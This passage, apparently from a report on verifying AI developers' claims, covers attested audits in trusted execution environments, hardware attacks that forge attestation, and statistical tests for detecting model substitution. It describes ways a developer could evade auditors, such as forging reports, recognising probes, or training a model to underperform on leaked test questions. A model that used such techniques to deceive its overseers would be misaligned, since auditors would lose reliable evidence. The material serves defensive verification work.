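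For computing use, the negative claim is that D did no other large training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates two ways this could be false. D might have hidden work on clusters it declared, or it might own clusters it never declared. A method can solve the first problem without addressing the second, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) does by design. In either case, A needs something besides more signatures. A could require receipts for all workloads to add up to the data centres' known capacity, as in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). It could also rely on a physical limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of chips whose external connections are too slow for them to join a larger training run, whatever D says they were doing.

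### Who may see, and who may deny

The exchange must keep M's weights secret from A and A's questions secret from D, except for what the agreed result reveals. If D sees the questions early, it could train M to do badly on them, and A may wrongly conclude that M lacks the ability being tested. If the weights leak, the 12 percent result still holds, but the hospital may believe that M is available only behind D's safety filters while a thief is running a copy without them.

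The record must also be the same for all its readers. Otherwise, D could show A a declaration of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and show a regulator a much smaller one, and the regulator would assume that A had checked the smaller figure. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) calls this property non-equivocation and treats it, like binding, as a game that an attacker tries to win. It proves that, for its own design, the attacker cannot win without breaking standard cryptography.

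Accountability means that a party cannot later deny what it sent, which authenticity alone does not guarantee. If D and A authenticated their messages with a secret key that only the two of them shared, A would know that a message it had not written came from D, but the hospital could not tell which of them had written it. If D sent a transcript showing 20 percent and later disowned it, a regulator might conclude that A had invented the finding. D's signature on the transcript prevents that.

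Finally, the exchange must guarantee that no data carries over from one session to the next. Suppose A begins with a practice session that includes worked solutions, and the solutions stay in the machine's memory. M then scores 20 percent on the real test instead of the 12 percent it would have scored without them, and A concludes that M is more dangerous than it is.

### The six goals of Attestable Audits

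Schnabl and colleagues' procedure runs the test inside a TEE and logs the attested result. The six security goals they set for it correspond to the guarantees as follows.

| Goal | What it requires | Guarantee | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The attestation contains hashes of the model's weights and code | Binding, integrity | Which other models D runs |
| Audit verifiability | The result belongs to an approved version of the audit | Binding, integrity | Whether the approved test is a good one |
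| Confidentiality | Weights and audit data stay secret | Confidentiality in both directions | Users may extract parts of the model through their prompts |
| Transparency | Hashes of the software, model and audit are public, and others can repeat the build | One consistent record, if all readers see the same log | Which runs had to be logged |
| Statelessness | Each session starts with empty memory | No residue | What D or a user stores outside the TEE |
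| Output verifiability | The user can check which model gave an answer | Authenticity and binding of answers | Answers that nobody checks |

The six do not include freshness, and the new keys each TEE creates when it starts only partly make up for the missing replay protection. Completeness is missing entirely, so a host could keep a bad result out of the log by cutting the TEE's connection. Accountability is partly covered, because a user can keep the attestation of an answer and show it to a regulator as proof that the audit missed something. But the hardware's signature identifies the machine, not the person at D who decided which model to load.

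### What each claim needs most

D's three claims do not depend on all the guarantees equally.

| Claim | Guarantees it needs most | Conclusion at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-use declaration | Completeness, integrity of logs kept over months, one consistent record, accountability | D used 3 × 10²⁵ operations for M and made no other run of that size |
| Evaluation result | Binding to model, test and settings; secrecy of the questions; completeness across repeated runs; no residue | 12 percent is a fair measure of M on this test |
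| Model identity claim | Authenticity of the machine, binding, freshness | D's customers are getting M now |

Freshness matters most for the identity claim, because the developer can replace a model overnight. It matters little for a training run that ended last year, although the auditor still has to know that the logs are original. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

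The identity claim covers all customers, so it also implies that no server gives any of them a model other than M. An attestation from one of D's servers shows only that this server loaded M. A customer who checks an attestation with every answer is protected, but A cannot infer from those checks that customers who don't check are also getting M.

### Guarantees that conflict

To show A that nothing is missing, D has to account for everything, including the work it most wants to hide. This conflict between completeness and confidentiality is sharpest over computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that declarations of compute use would contain a laboratory's core secrets, its weights and algorithms, whereas a list of the data centres it owns would be much less useful to a competitor. D could therefore declare its hardware fairly openly and keep tighter control over the account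 of how that hardware is used. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. That protects D better, but everyone else then has to rely on a few people's judgement that the account was complete. D would reveal less if it made a commitment to every run and opened a random sample, although the number of commitments would still indicate how fast it was working.

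Accountability conflicts with secrecy because a signature that convinces A also convinces everyone else. If a transcript leaks, D's signature proves it is authentic, whereas D could call an unsigned one a forgery. D and A could go back to a shared key, which would make a leaked transcript worthless as proof, but A would then have nothing to show a regulator in a dispute. The problem is worse for individuals. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), which proposes a ledger of how people's contributions influence AI systems, observes that signatures create privacy and coercion risks, and so allows people to sign under a pseudonym or through a steward. An employee of D who wanted to report an unlogged run might need the same protection, but A would then have to weigh the report without knowing the employee's identity.

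A's test raises the third conflict. Outsiders can judge the 500 questions only if they can read them, but once the questions are public, any developer can train on them. Schnabl and colleagues assume that auditors publish hashes and share the code and data only with regulators. A hash can show that A used the same test on two models, but not whether the test is any good. A could publish the questions when it retires the test, and anyone could then check them against the old hash. By then the hospital would have been relying on the result for some time, and questions about a dangerous capability may never be safe to publish.

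### Authentic evidence and valid inference

If every guarantee holds, then M and no other model answered A's questions in June, A has seen every run, and D never saw the questions. The 12 percent figure is then authentic, but someone still has to infer from it what M can do.

If each of the 500 questions offered eight possible answers, random guessing would score 12.5 percent. M's result would then fit either a model that lacks the relevant knowledge or one that conceals it. If the questions required written answers, the same result could mean that M had solved 60 hard problems. Zhao therefore wants evaluation claims to include a comparison with a trivial baseline, and quotes a warning in a draft from NIST, the American standards institute, that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets".

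Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to protect construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and ecological validity, which is whether the result carries over to real use. A test of chemical facts could lack construct validity if the danger lies in guiding a novice through laboratory work. It could lack ecological validity if A tested M alone but the hospital connects M to a search engine and a program that runs code. Ghanem and Al-Bander call the result of a badly designed but highly graded audit "well-attested irrelevance". The hospital would need a new test of M with both tools connected, because more attestation of the old test would not help.

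## Hardware attestation when the developer owns the machine

Suppose A's 500-question test runs inside a TEE on a server in D's building. A never visits the building and receives only a report signed by the server's processor. Whether A can rely on that report depends on how the processor produces it and on what D can do to a processor it owns.

### From start-up to the first secret

In outline, attestation takes six steps.

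1. As the server starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The chain begins with code that the manufacturer built into the processor.
2. The processor keeps a running record of the hashes. When a new hash *h* arrives, it replaces the old value *v* with H(*v*, *h*), so the final value depends on every piece of software and on the order of loading. This final value is the measurement, *m*.
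3. Software inside the TEE generates a new key pair and keeps the secret key in the TEE's encrypted memory.
4. A sends a nonce, *n*, and the processor returns the report Sign_K(*m*, *d*, *n*). Here *d* is data that the software in the TEE supplies, in this case the hash of its new public key, and K is a signing key that should never leave the chip.
5. A checks the report.
6. If the report passes, A encrypts its questions to the new public key, and D does the same with M's weights.

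For step 5, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* lists three checks. Certificates must link K to the manufacturer, *m* must match a reference value that A trusts, and *n* must be fresh. A also has to hash the public key it received and compare the result with *d*. Otherwise D could send a genuine report along with a public key of its own, and A would be encrypting the questions to D. (Joining the report to a network connection raises further problems, which SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes.)

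The attestation report covers one virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the server with others. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out that the server's owner can start a second virtual machine on the same server, with a different model and no monitoring. The two are isolated from each other, so the attested machine cannot detect the second.

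### What the hash refers to

If *m* matches the reference value, A knows that the server loaded the same software that the value's publisher hashed. To find out what the software does, somebody has to read its source code and establish that it produced the program with that hash.

Ordinary software builds make the second part hard. A compiler may write the date or a folder name into the finished program, so two people who compile the same source code can get different files with different hashes. In a reproducible build, the developer specifies every input, including the compiler and the libraries, by its hash, and anyone who repeats the build gets an identical file. A can then compile the test program, compute *m* for itself, and ignore any reference value that D supplies.

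Full reproducibility is still unusual, according to Gloria Z. Many projects instead have an outside service such as GitHub Actions compile the program and sign a statement of where it came from, which means A must trust another company. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* suggests that business partners can often agree on signed files and measured builds without reading all of each other's code, but that high-assurance uses may still need source review or reproducible builds. An audit is surely one of those uses, because A suspects the company that wrote much of the software. If D regards its software for running M as a trade secret, A could read it under a nondisclosure agreement, or D could run M on openly available software for the test.

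A measurement can also leave out something important. Gloria Z cites a review of WhatsApp's private AI service by the security firm Trail of Bits, which found that settings outside the measurement were a major source of weaknesses. If the maximum answer length were such a setting, D could cut M's answers short and lower its score without changing *m*. A hash of the model can have similar gaps. If the software hashes the weights before compressing them, the hash doesn't cover the changes made by compression. If the hashing rules don't fix the order of the numbers, two quite different models could share a hash even if the hash function is secure.

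### When the model spans several chips

A large model runs on several graphics chips, and the processor's measurement does not cover them. Each graphics chip therefore has its own key, certificate and report. A program in the processor's TEE collects and checks these reports, then sets up an encrypted link to each chip. The program should load M's weights only after every chip has passed, and A should receive all the reports together.

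Protection can now extend across several chips, at least within one server, though much of the 2025 literature treated this capability as missing. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes assigning several NVIDIA graphics chips to one protected virtual machine. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the performance overhead on a server with eight B200 chips by running the same work with the protection on and off.

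With the protection on, a large model answered requests about 3 percent slower on all eight chips and 1.5 percent slower on four. Training took 10 to 13 percent longer with 16-bit numbers, and 24 percent longer in one test with 8-bit numbers. Most of the delay came from encrypting traffic between the chips, and the calculations took almost no extra time. Software not adapted to the protection lost 30 to 40 percent of its speed. The slowdown was also larger for short answers, at about 14 percent for answers of 256 tokens and 1 percent for answers of 2,048. For a single chip, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports an overhead of under 7 percent for a small Llama model and close to zero for a larger one.

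Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they assumed the hardware was secure. But even if the true cost were several times higher, it would not be a major obstacle to a 500-question audit.

Scale is a bigger obstacle. The eight chips have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory in total, which would hold 1.4 trillion weights at one byte each and leave little memory for anything else. Larger models need several servers, and the protection blocks direct transfers between graphics chips in different servers, so the data has to pass through the processors. Training needs far more machines. Asad and Grunseid measured roughly 550 trillion operations a second per chip with 16-bit numbers. At that speed, M's 3 × 10²⁵ training operations would occupy about 800 such servers for 100 days, even if they lost no time communicating.

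NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system is meant to extend the protection to a whole rack of 72 graphics chips and 36 processors. *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (CRN Asia, 2026) covered the announcement in January, and NVIDIA now lists the rack as in full production. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale TEE, but Asad and Grunseid's measurements don't cover it.

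Asad and Grunseid note that the protection also disables the tools that record in detail what a graphics chip is doing, because those records could leak secrets. This means A can't use those tools to look for work that D has not declared.

### What the auditor has to trust

A's checks ultimately depend on trusting the chip maker, which put a secret into each chip at the factory and certifies the signing keys derived from it. Gloria Z observes that anyone who holds such a key, or can certify a new one, could in principle produce valid reports for any measurement without having the chip. A also has to assume that the maker designed the isolation and encryption correctly, because outsiders can rarely inspect those designs.

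The firmware that isolates and measures the TEE also has to be sound. The report should include the firmware's version number, and A has to reject versions with known flaws. If a flaw is discovered after A accepts a report, A may have to reject the next one even though nothing on the server has changed.

Both K and the TEE's own secret key must be stored where neither the server's software nor anyone who opens the case can reach them. If D obtained the TEE's key, it could read the questions even though the attestation report was true.

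A may leave the checking to a verification service. In NVIDIA's scheme, a key-release authority holds the reference values and releases the key to the model's weights only when the evidence matches them. NVIDIA says the scheme does not protect against a compromised administrator of this service. If D ran the service, D could approve its own software, so A should run the verifier itself or choose an operator that doesn't depend on D.

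### Attacks on the hardware

If D obtained K, it could sign any *m*, *d* and *n* it liked. Researchers showed in October 2025 that they could recover the keys that sign attestations on current Intel and AMD server processors by observing traffic between the processor and its memory, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports. Their attack, TEE.fail, also defeated attestation for NVIDIA's graphics chips, which depends on the processor's TEE.

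DDRop, an attack published in September 2026, can falsify the measurement *m* without stealing the key K. To make encrypting a large memory practical, processors with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP do not check that the data they read back is the latest version (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). By making a processor accept old data, the researchers could overwrite the stored measurement on TDX, Intel's technology for protected virtual machines. The report would then describe software that wasn't running, even though its signature was genuine and its nonce was fresh.

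Some attacks need little or no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how the operator of an AMD server could forge its attestation reports using only software. BadRAM, an earlier attack covered in *AMD VM security tools can be bypassed*, normally required physical access to a memory module, but software was enough if the module's settings were unlocked.

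| Attack | What failed | Access needed | Makers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Isolation of protected memory on AMD | Physical, or software if the memory module was unlocked | AMD issued firmware fixes and recommended locked modules |
| WireTap (2025) | Secrecy of protected memory | Physical; older memory type | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Integrity of protected memory | Physical; older memory type | Out of scope |
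| TEE.fail (2025) | Secrecy of protected memory and attestation keys | Physical, with equipment costing under $1,000 | Out of scope; no fix planned |
| Fabricked (2026) | Secrecy and integrity of memory, and authenticity of reports, on AMD | Control of the server's software and firmware | AMD issued firmware updates |
| DDRop (2026) | Freshness of memory; on Intel TDX, also the truth of the report | Control of the software and brief physical access, with a device costing under $200 | Out of scope |

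How chip makers respond to an attack depends mostly on whether it requires physical access. According to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), the company declined to fix TEE.fail because its threat model excludes physical attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* records a fix for a flaw that malicious software on the host could exploit. But AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced extra protection against a physical attack that the company considered out of scope. A fix for DDRop may require new hardware, since SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that no simple software patch is feasible.

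Side channels, which reveal secrets through timing or other traces of a computation, are also outside AMD's threat model. AMD's *SNPeek* bulletin mentions features in newer processors that address some of them.

### Why "out of scope" weighs more in an audit

The exclusion of physical attacks is less of a problem for a company that rents a cloud server. It worries about intruders and dishonest technicians, whom the cloud host also wants to keep away from the machines. When D owns the server, the company under audit controls the locked cages, cameras and guards. D can practise an attack on an identical server and remove any attack device before A visits, which may leave no evidence. DDRop copied a protected machine's memory under TDX's default settings and then restored the original data, so the machine showed no sign of tampering.

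The developer might not have to open the server that runs the test. If the auditor accepts a report from any genuine chip of the right type, a key extracted from one server can sign reports for all the others. The auditor should therefore record which keys belong to the audited servers, so that the developer would have to break into one of those.

Descriptions of the technology often obscure what it does not protect against. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* repeats a claim that attestation ensures the system is "tamper-proof", though NVIDIA's own threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a similar claim from another vendor. A regulator who relied on either could easily think that D's ownership of the server made no difference.

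### Guards, simpler devices and open designs

The most direct remedy is to avoid leaving D alone with the machine. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a proposal for checking agreements between rival states, makes physical security a prerequisite. Inspectors would control access and confirm that devices are correctly wired and installed, without examining the inside of the chips. Seals and signing keys would add protection but would never be the only defence.

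This would make TEE.fail and DDRop much harder to carry out, since both require attaching a device. But if D had extracted a server's key before the guards arrived, D could sign false reports elsewhere while the server sat untouched in a sealed room. A could reduce this risk by buying the servers itself and keeping them under watch from delivery.

Another remedy is to move the checking to a smaller device with a single job. Harack and colleagues propose installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres, together with a mutually verified data centre that can run private computations. They think serious effort could make this work within a few years. A device that only records and hashes traffic, such as a network tap, has far fewer parts to inspect than an AI processor and doesn't have to be fast at arithmetic. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) set out more ambitious plans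 to add hardware to AI chips, with open designs and resistance to tampering even by states.

Suitable hardware is beginning to appear. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes small chips with a protective layer that detects physical attacks and stops a tampered chip from starting. They are intended for uses such as defence and data-centre networking, and samples are due in the second half of 2027. AMD cautions that the chips are not tamper-proof.

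Gloria Z would also like chip makers to publish the designs of their security components, as projects such as OpenTitan already do. One reader, replying to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considered open designs less important because a law could require makers to show their designs to outside experts. Either approach could expose a design flaw or a deliberate back door, but neither would show that the chip in D's server matches the design or that nobody kept a copy of its key at the factory.

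### Attestation by several makers

The arrangement that Schnabl and colleagues suggest, repeating the test on several makers' chips, lowers one risk and raises another. Suppose A accepts a result only if all the chips agree, there are *k* makers, and D has an independent probability *p* of breaking each one's protection. For a false result to pass, D must break them all, which has probability

*p*ᵏ.

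For a secret to leak, D needs to break only one, which has probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With one maker and *p* = 0.1, both risks are 10 percent. With three makers, the risk of a false result falls to 0.1 percent, while the risk of a leak rises to about 27 percent.

If all three chips must agree, a single faulty chip can block a true result. If A accepted any result that two of the three supported, one faulty chip could not do this, and the risk of a false result would be 2.8 percent. The risk of a leak would still be 27 percent. Chips from different makers may also round numbers differently, so M might answer 60 questions correctly on one and 61 on another. A would have to decide in advance how large a difference to tolerate.

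The independence assumption is doubtful. DDRop affects both Intel and AMD because both left out the same check on memory, and TEE.fail affected attestation for all three makers' products. If one method breaks every chip, adding makers barely reduces the risk of a false result. Errors in A's test program would also recur on every chip.

Who loses from a leak depends on where the chips are. If they are on the developer's premises, the most likely physical attacker is the developer, which already has the model's weights but would like to see the auditor's questions. The weights are at risk if the chips are on the auditor's premises. Similarly, in the compute-verification proposal, the verifier relies on the evaluation environment for an accurate answer, the developer relies on it to reveal nothing more, and confidential data never leaves the monitored site. The developer's physical security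 would then help protect the weights, while chips from several makers would protect the result.

That leaves A's questions exposed, but if D has to commit to the hash of M before A sends them, D can't use leaked questions to retrain M for this test. A would still need new questions for the next test.

### Can TEEs bear this weight?

Supporters point out that the technology is already in use. A Lawfare article argues that privacy-preserving verification of AI is possible now, and cites a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants inspected each other's code, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Gloria Z adds that Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built private AI services on TEEs because customers value privacy, so the industry has commercial reasons to fix many of the problems auditors care about. She considers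 the known attacks numerous but fixable. A zero-knowledge proof would need no trusted chip, but it would slow the model down by several orders of magnitude.

Some doubt that rivals will ever trust the same chip. *If you can't trust then verify* argues that each side would trust only domestic chips, but that adversaries can agree to physical inspection. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) asks whether industries have relied on exaggerated promises about TEEs. Gloria Z is optimistic, but she considers the present weaknesses unacceptable for an international treaty and thinks it is still unsettled who controls the chips' keys.

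Much of the disagreement arises because each side assumes a different adversary. Attestation works well against a careless D, and it also limits what an employee without access to the server room can do. A covert D would have to weigh the risk that someone who helped open a server would talk, but the attack itself might leave no trace. If D will cheat whatever the risk, attestation from a machine in its sole custody is weak evidence, and A needs guards, independently supplied hardware, or both.

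Commercial demand may not close that gap. Gloria Z notes that companies gain little from making their services robust against extreme adversaries, and customers who want private conversations usually have no reason to pay for protection against a developer that would take apart its own servers. Auditors and regulators would probably have to ask for that protection and find someone to pay for it.

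## Checking that the audited model is the one in use

The developer's third claim is that its customers get the same model the auditor tested. The best evidence is a match between the hash of the model's weights that the auditor recorded at the audit and the hash that each of the developer's servers reports through remote attestation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes also checking the code, so that a trusted execution environment (TEE) runs the same code and weights in deployment as at evaluation.

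Customers use a whole service, however, and the weights are only one part of it. A matching hash leaves out the following:

- D puts a system prompt, which is a standing instruction, ahead of each customer's text. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, tested one that told a model to advertise a vitamin supplement whenever health came up. A prompt like this requires no change to the weights.
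- Filters block some requests before they reach M and some answers before they reach the customer. D can loosen them overnight.
- A router may send easy requests to a cheaper model, while the server that A checked still reports M's hash.
- Tools such as a search engine give M abilities that it lacks on its own.
- D may serve a copy of M with rounded weights, which fails the comparison even if D has been honest.

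The software that runs the weights can also change the answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug that stopped Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens. Nobody caught it for weeks, although some English questions got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. The weights were presumably intact, so a hash check would not have revealed the bug.

The auditor and the developer can close part of this gap by listing the system prompt, filters, tools and settings in one configuration file and recording its hash beside that of the weights. Routing is harder to check because the file contains only the routing rule. To know that the developer follows the rule, the auditor would need attestations from the router and from every model it can send requests to.

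### Compressed copies

Schnabl and colleagues handle rounded weights by attesting to the conversion. D loads M into a TEE as it would for an audit, but the software there produces a compressed model, M_q, hashes both files, and returns M_q to D encrypted. The hardware signs a statement linking the two hashes, and the statement goes into the transparency log. If a server later reports the hash of M_q, anyone can look up the entry and see that M_q came from M.

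The entry proves that M_q was derived from M, but not that it behaves like M. Schnabl and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 3.1 on 500 multiple-choice questions. A 4-bit version in the TEE answered 51.4 percent correctly, while a 16-bit version on a graphics chip answered 58.9 percent correctly. The two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in, so compression may not explain the whole gap. The rates of toxic answers were almost the same, at 2.4 and 2.6 percent, so compression may affect one property and barely change another.

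Schnabl and colleagues suggest that D could deploy the full model M while others accept the audit of the compressed model M_q as a valid approximation. This is risky when the audit measures a dangerous capability, because M might score well above M_q's 12 percent. If D instead tests M and sells M_q, compression may have weakened the model's refusals.

They also expect the conversion step to handle fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples. A fine-tuned model would have an equally genuine record of descent, even if the training had removed all its refusals. A should therefore test every version that D deploys.

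### Comparing answers from outside

An auditor without access to D's servers can still send questions to the public service. Asking the model its name tells the auditor little, because a system prompt can supply any name. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) told three models that they were Llama, made by Meta. Identity checks based on the models' own answers then became much less accurate.

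Word-for-word comparison fails too, because M picks its words partly at random. Turning the randomness off doesn't solve the problem. When Cai and colleagues did so for 100 questions, the services they tried never gave exactly the same answers as the researchers' own copies of the models.

A therefore has to compare two collections of answers, using a two-sample test. Let P be the distribution of M's answers to a set of questions, and Q the distribution of the service's answers. The null hypothesis is P = Q, and the alternative is P ≠ Q. A calculates a statistic that tends to be small when P = Q, and rejects the null hypothesis if the statistic is too large.

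A can make two kinds of error. It can accuse an honest D, and A sets the probability of this false positive in advance, usually at 5 or 1 percent. It can also miss a substitution. The probability of catching a substitution is the test's *power*, which rises with the number of answers and with the difference between the two models.

An auditor can check that a service is running the audited model without having a copy of the model's weights. During the audit, the auditor collects the model's answers to a set of questions inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and keeps both the questions and answers secret. Months later, it can put the same questions to the service and compare the answers. The system prompt and the degree of randomness must be the same both times, or an honest service may fail the check.

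Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out this approach and recommended a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If *y* and *y*′ are two of M's answers to a question, and *z* and *z*′ are two of the service's, then

MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)].

Here E is an average over many pairs, and *k* counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose answers are 50 tokens long. Two answers from M agree at 20 positions on average, and so do two from the service, but an answer from M and one from the service agree at only 16. The MMD is 20 + 20 − 2 × 16 = 8. If the models were identical, it would be zero, apart from random variation.

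To estimate how large a value chance alone could produce, A can pool the two sets of answers, split them again at random and recalculate the value, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5 percent of the recalculated values are at least as large as the original, A rejects the null hypothesis at the 5 percent level.

With an average of ten answers to each of 25 questions, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against models that Gao and colleagues had compressed or watermarked (given a hidden pattern that marks their text as machine-made). A version that compared characters instead of tokens detected every swap between unrelated models, but it detected some swaps within the Llama family only about three-quarters of the time.

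Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. The test had a false-positive rate of 1 percent, so 31 services running those weights unchanged would have produced less than one false alarm on average. Some services' answers differed from the original's as much as those of an entirely different model would have. Each audit cost under a dollar.

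A failed test doesn't reveal the cause, which might be compression, a hidden prompt or a bug. A pass is also only weak evidence that the model is the right one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three shadow APIs, third-party services that claim to offer well-known models. Answers sold as coming from GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini failed on two sets of questions. The paper warns that a pass would not certify a service, because the test covers only the answers sampled.

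### When only some requests go elsewhere

A provider can save money by substituting a cheaper model for only some of its customers' requests. Suppose D sends a share *s* of requests to another model. The service's answers are then a mixture of the two models' answers, and the MMD, which is a squared distance, falls to *s*² times its value under full substitution. That is 4 percent of the full value when D substitutes 20 percent of requests, and 0.01 percent when D substitutes 1 percent.

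Cai and colleagues found much the same in practice. When a compressed copy supplied a fifth of the answers, the test rejected the service about 5 percent of the time, which is how often it would reject an honest one. For smaller models, its power stayed below 20 percent even when the compressed copy supplied every answer. The median power of 77.4 percent reported by Gao and colleagues does not show weak results like these.

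A has a much better chance if a single answer can give the other model away, for instance by failing a question that M always gets right. If 1 percent of requests go to such a model, the probability that 300 random probes all miss it is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A would therefore catch the substitution about 95 percent of the time. If the share were 0.1 percent, A would need about 3,000 probes for the same confidence.

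This calculation assumes that every probe has an independent chance of reaching the other model. If D always serves the other model to the same 1 percent of customers, 300 probes from one account reveal no more than one probe would, and A has a 99 percent chance of missing the substitution. A would need to spread the probes over 300 accounts. Cai and colleagues also point out that providers may reroute requests under heavy load, so A should send some probes at busy times.

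The calculation also assumes that D treats A's probes like anyone else's requests. If D recognised half of them and always answered those with M, the chance of missing the other model would rise to 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22 percent. If D recognised all of them, A would never see the other model. Probes therefore have to resemble ordinary traffic in their wording, timing and account history. D can easily recognise questions from published benchmarks, so they make poor probes. A could ask customers such as the hospital to send probes from their own accounts, mixed in with their usual work.

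An auditor also needs to know what share of requests is answered by a substituted model, because a rare fault and a policy of saving money call for different responses. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test that detects full substitution and estimates this share. Its main benchmark covers 16 models from 10 families, including pairs from the same family, which are harder to tell apart.

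### Recomputing the answers

The auditor could avoid sending test requests that the developer might recognise by checking answers the developer has already given to real customers. Someone with a trusted copy of the audited model, such as the one in the audit's trusted execution environment (TEE), runs the same requests on it and checks whether it would have produced those answers.

The check has to allow for small rounding differences. Computers round numbers at every step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order may depend on how many requests a chip is handling. That can change which word the model picks, and then the rest of the answer changes too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model received the same input 1,000 times with randomness turned off and produced 80 different answers.

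TOPLOC compares the model's internal values. For each token, the last layer of a small Llama model produces 4,096 values. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest, which rounding affects least, and packs them into 258 bytes. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating the text, and compares the values. It rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent (roughly, their order of magnitude), or if the remaining digits differ too much.

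In experiments by Ong and colleagues, honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 mismatches. A short hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67, and a different model caused at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests, but they expect slight fine-tuning and small prompt edits to be harder to detect. The margin between 16-bit and 8-bit calculation was also small.

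There is a more basic limitation. A matching record shows that the text is consistent with M, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that M wrote the text. Their own method, Token-DiFR, therefore checks how the service chose each token. A model gives every possible token *i* a score, ℓᵢ. Common software then adds random noise, *gᵢ*, multiplied by a temperature, *T*, and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, they get the same noise and should nearly always pick the same token. When the provider reports token *c* and the verifier gets token *v*, the discrepancy is

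(ℓᵥ + *Tgᵥ*) − (ℓ_c + *Tg_c*).

Numerical noise produces small discrepancies, while a different model produces many large ones. In the tests, over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly between honest parties. The method distinguished 4-bit compression from honest service almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model, a slight change of temperature was hard to detect when the honest runs came from several kinds of chip.

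A verifier doesn't have to recompute everything. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained partly on computers that the organisers did not trust. The organisers used TOPLOC to check the work at random, so that the people running those computers could not predict which parts would be checked. D could submit records of its customers' requests to the same kind of check, but A would have to see some of those requests, and the hospital's might contain patients' records. A would also need receipts from customers, because otherwise D could submit a clean set of answers that no customer ever received.

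### Services that name no model

Some developers release models under code names before announcing them, so there is no identity claim to check. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) proposes identifying these models in four stages. The auditor first recovers the service's original specifications from web archives, then looks for known models with matching specifications. The auditor next compares how the services count tokens, and finally examines behaviour, such as which kinds of image or sound the model accepts.

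The third stage relies on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which related models often share. Each service adds a hidden prompt of fixed length, so if two services use the same tokenizer, their token counts should differ by the same amount for every text. Different tokenizers can also produce a constant difference by chance on short texts, so Xi requires long ones too. In one test, three unrelated models looked like matches on short texts, and the long texts ruled out all three.

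Xi applied the protocol to Ox Alpha, an anonymous model that appeared on 20 August 2026. Xi narrowed a catalogue of 422 models to six candidates by matching two specifications. Ox Alpha's token counts differed from those of two models in the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM family by exactly 75 on every text compared. On 23 August the evidence pointed to GLM-5.3. Three days later Zhipu revealed that the model was GLM-5.3-Flash, a variant Xi had not predicted.

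The protocol requires the answer "cannot attribute" when the evidence is too weak. Xi gave that answer for a model called Aurora, whose only known specification was common at the time. The same rule would suit A. If A's tests find no difference but had little power to find one, A should report that it could not establish which model was in use.

Ox Alpha is the only case in which Xi identified a model blind and the developer later confirmed it, but Xi did not file a separate, timestamped prediction beforehand. Token counts are at best an easy way to flag a problem with D's claim. They revealed a switch from a GLM model to an OpenAI model in a controlled test, but a compressed copy of M would produce the same counts as M. D's own service also reports the counts, and Xi showed that forged counts could pass the third stage, although the model's output then named its real developer.

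### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

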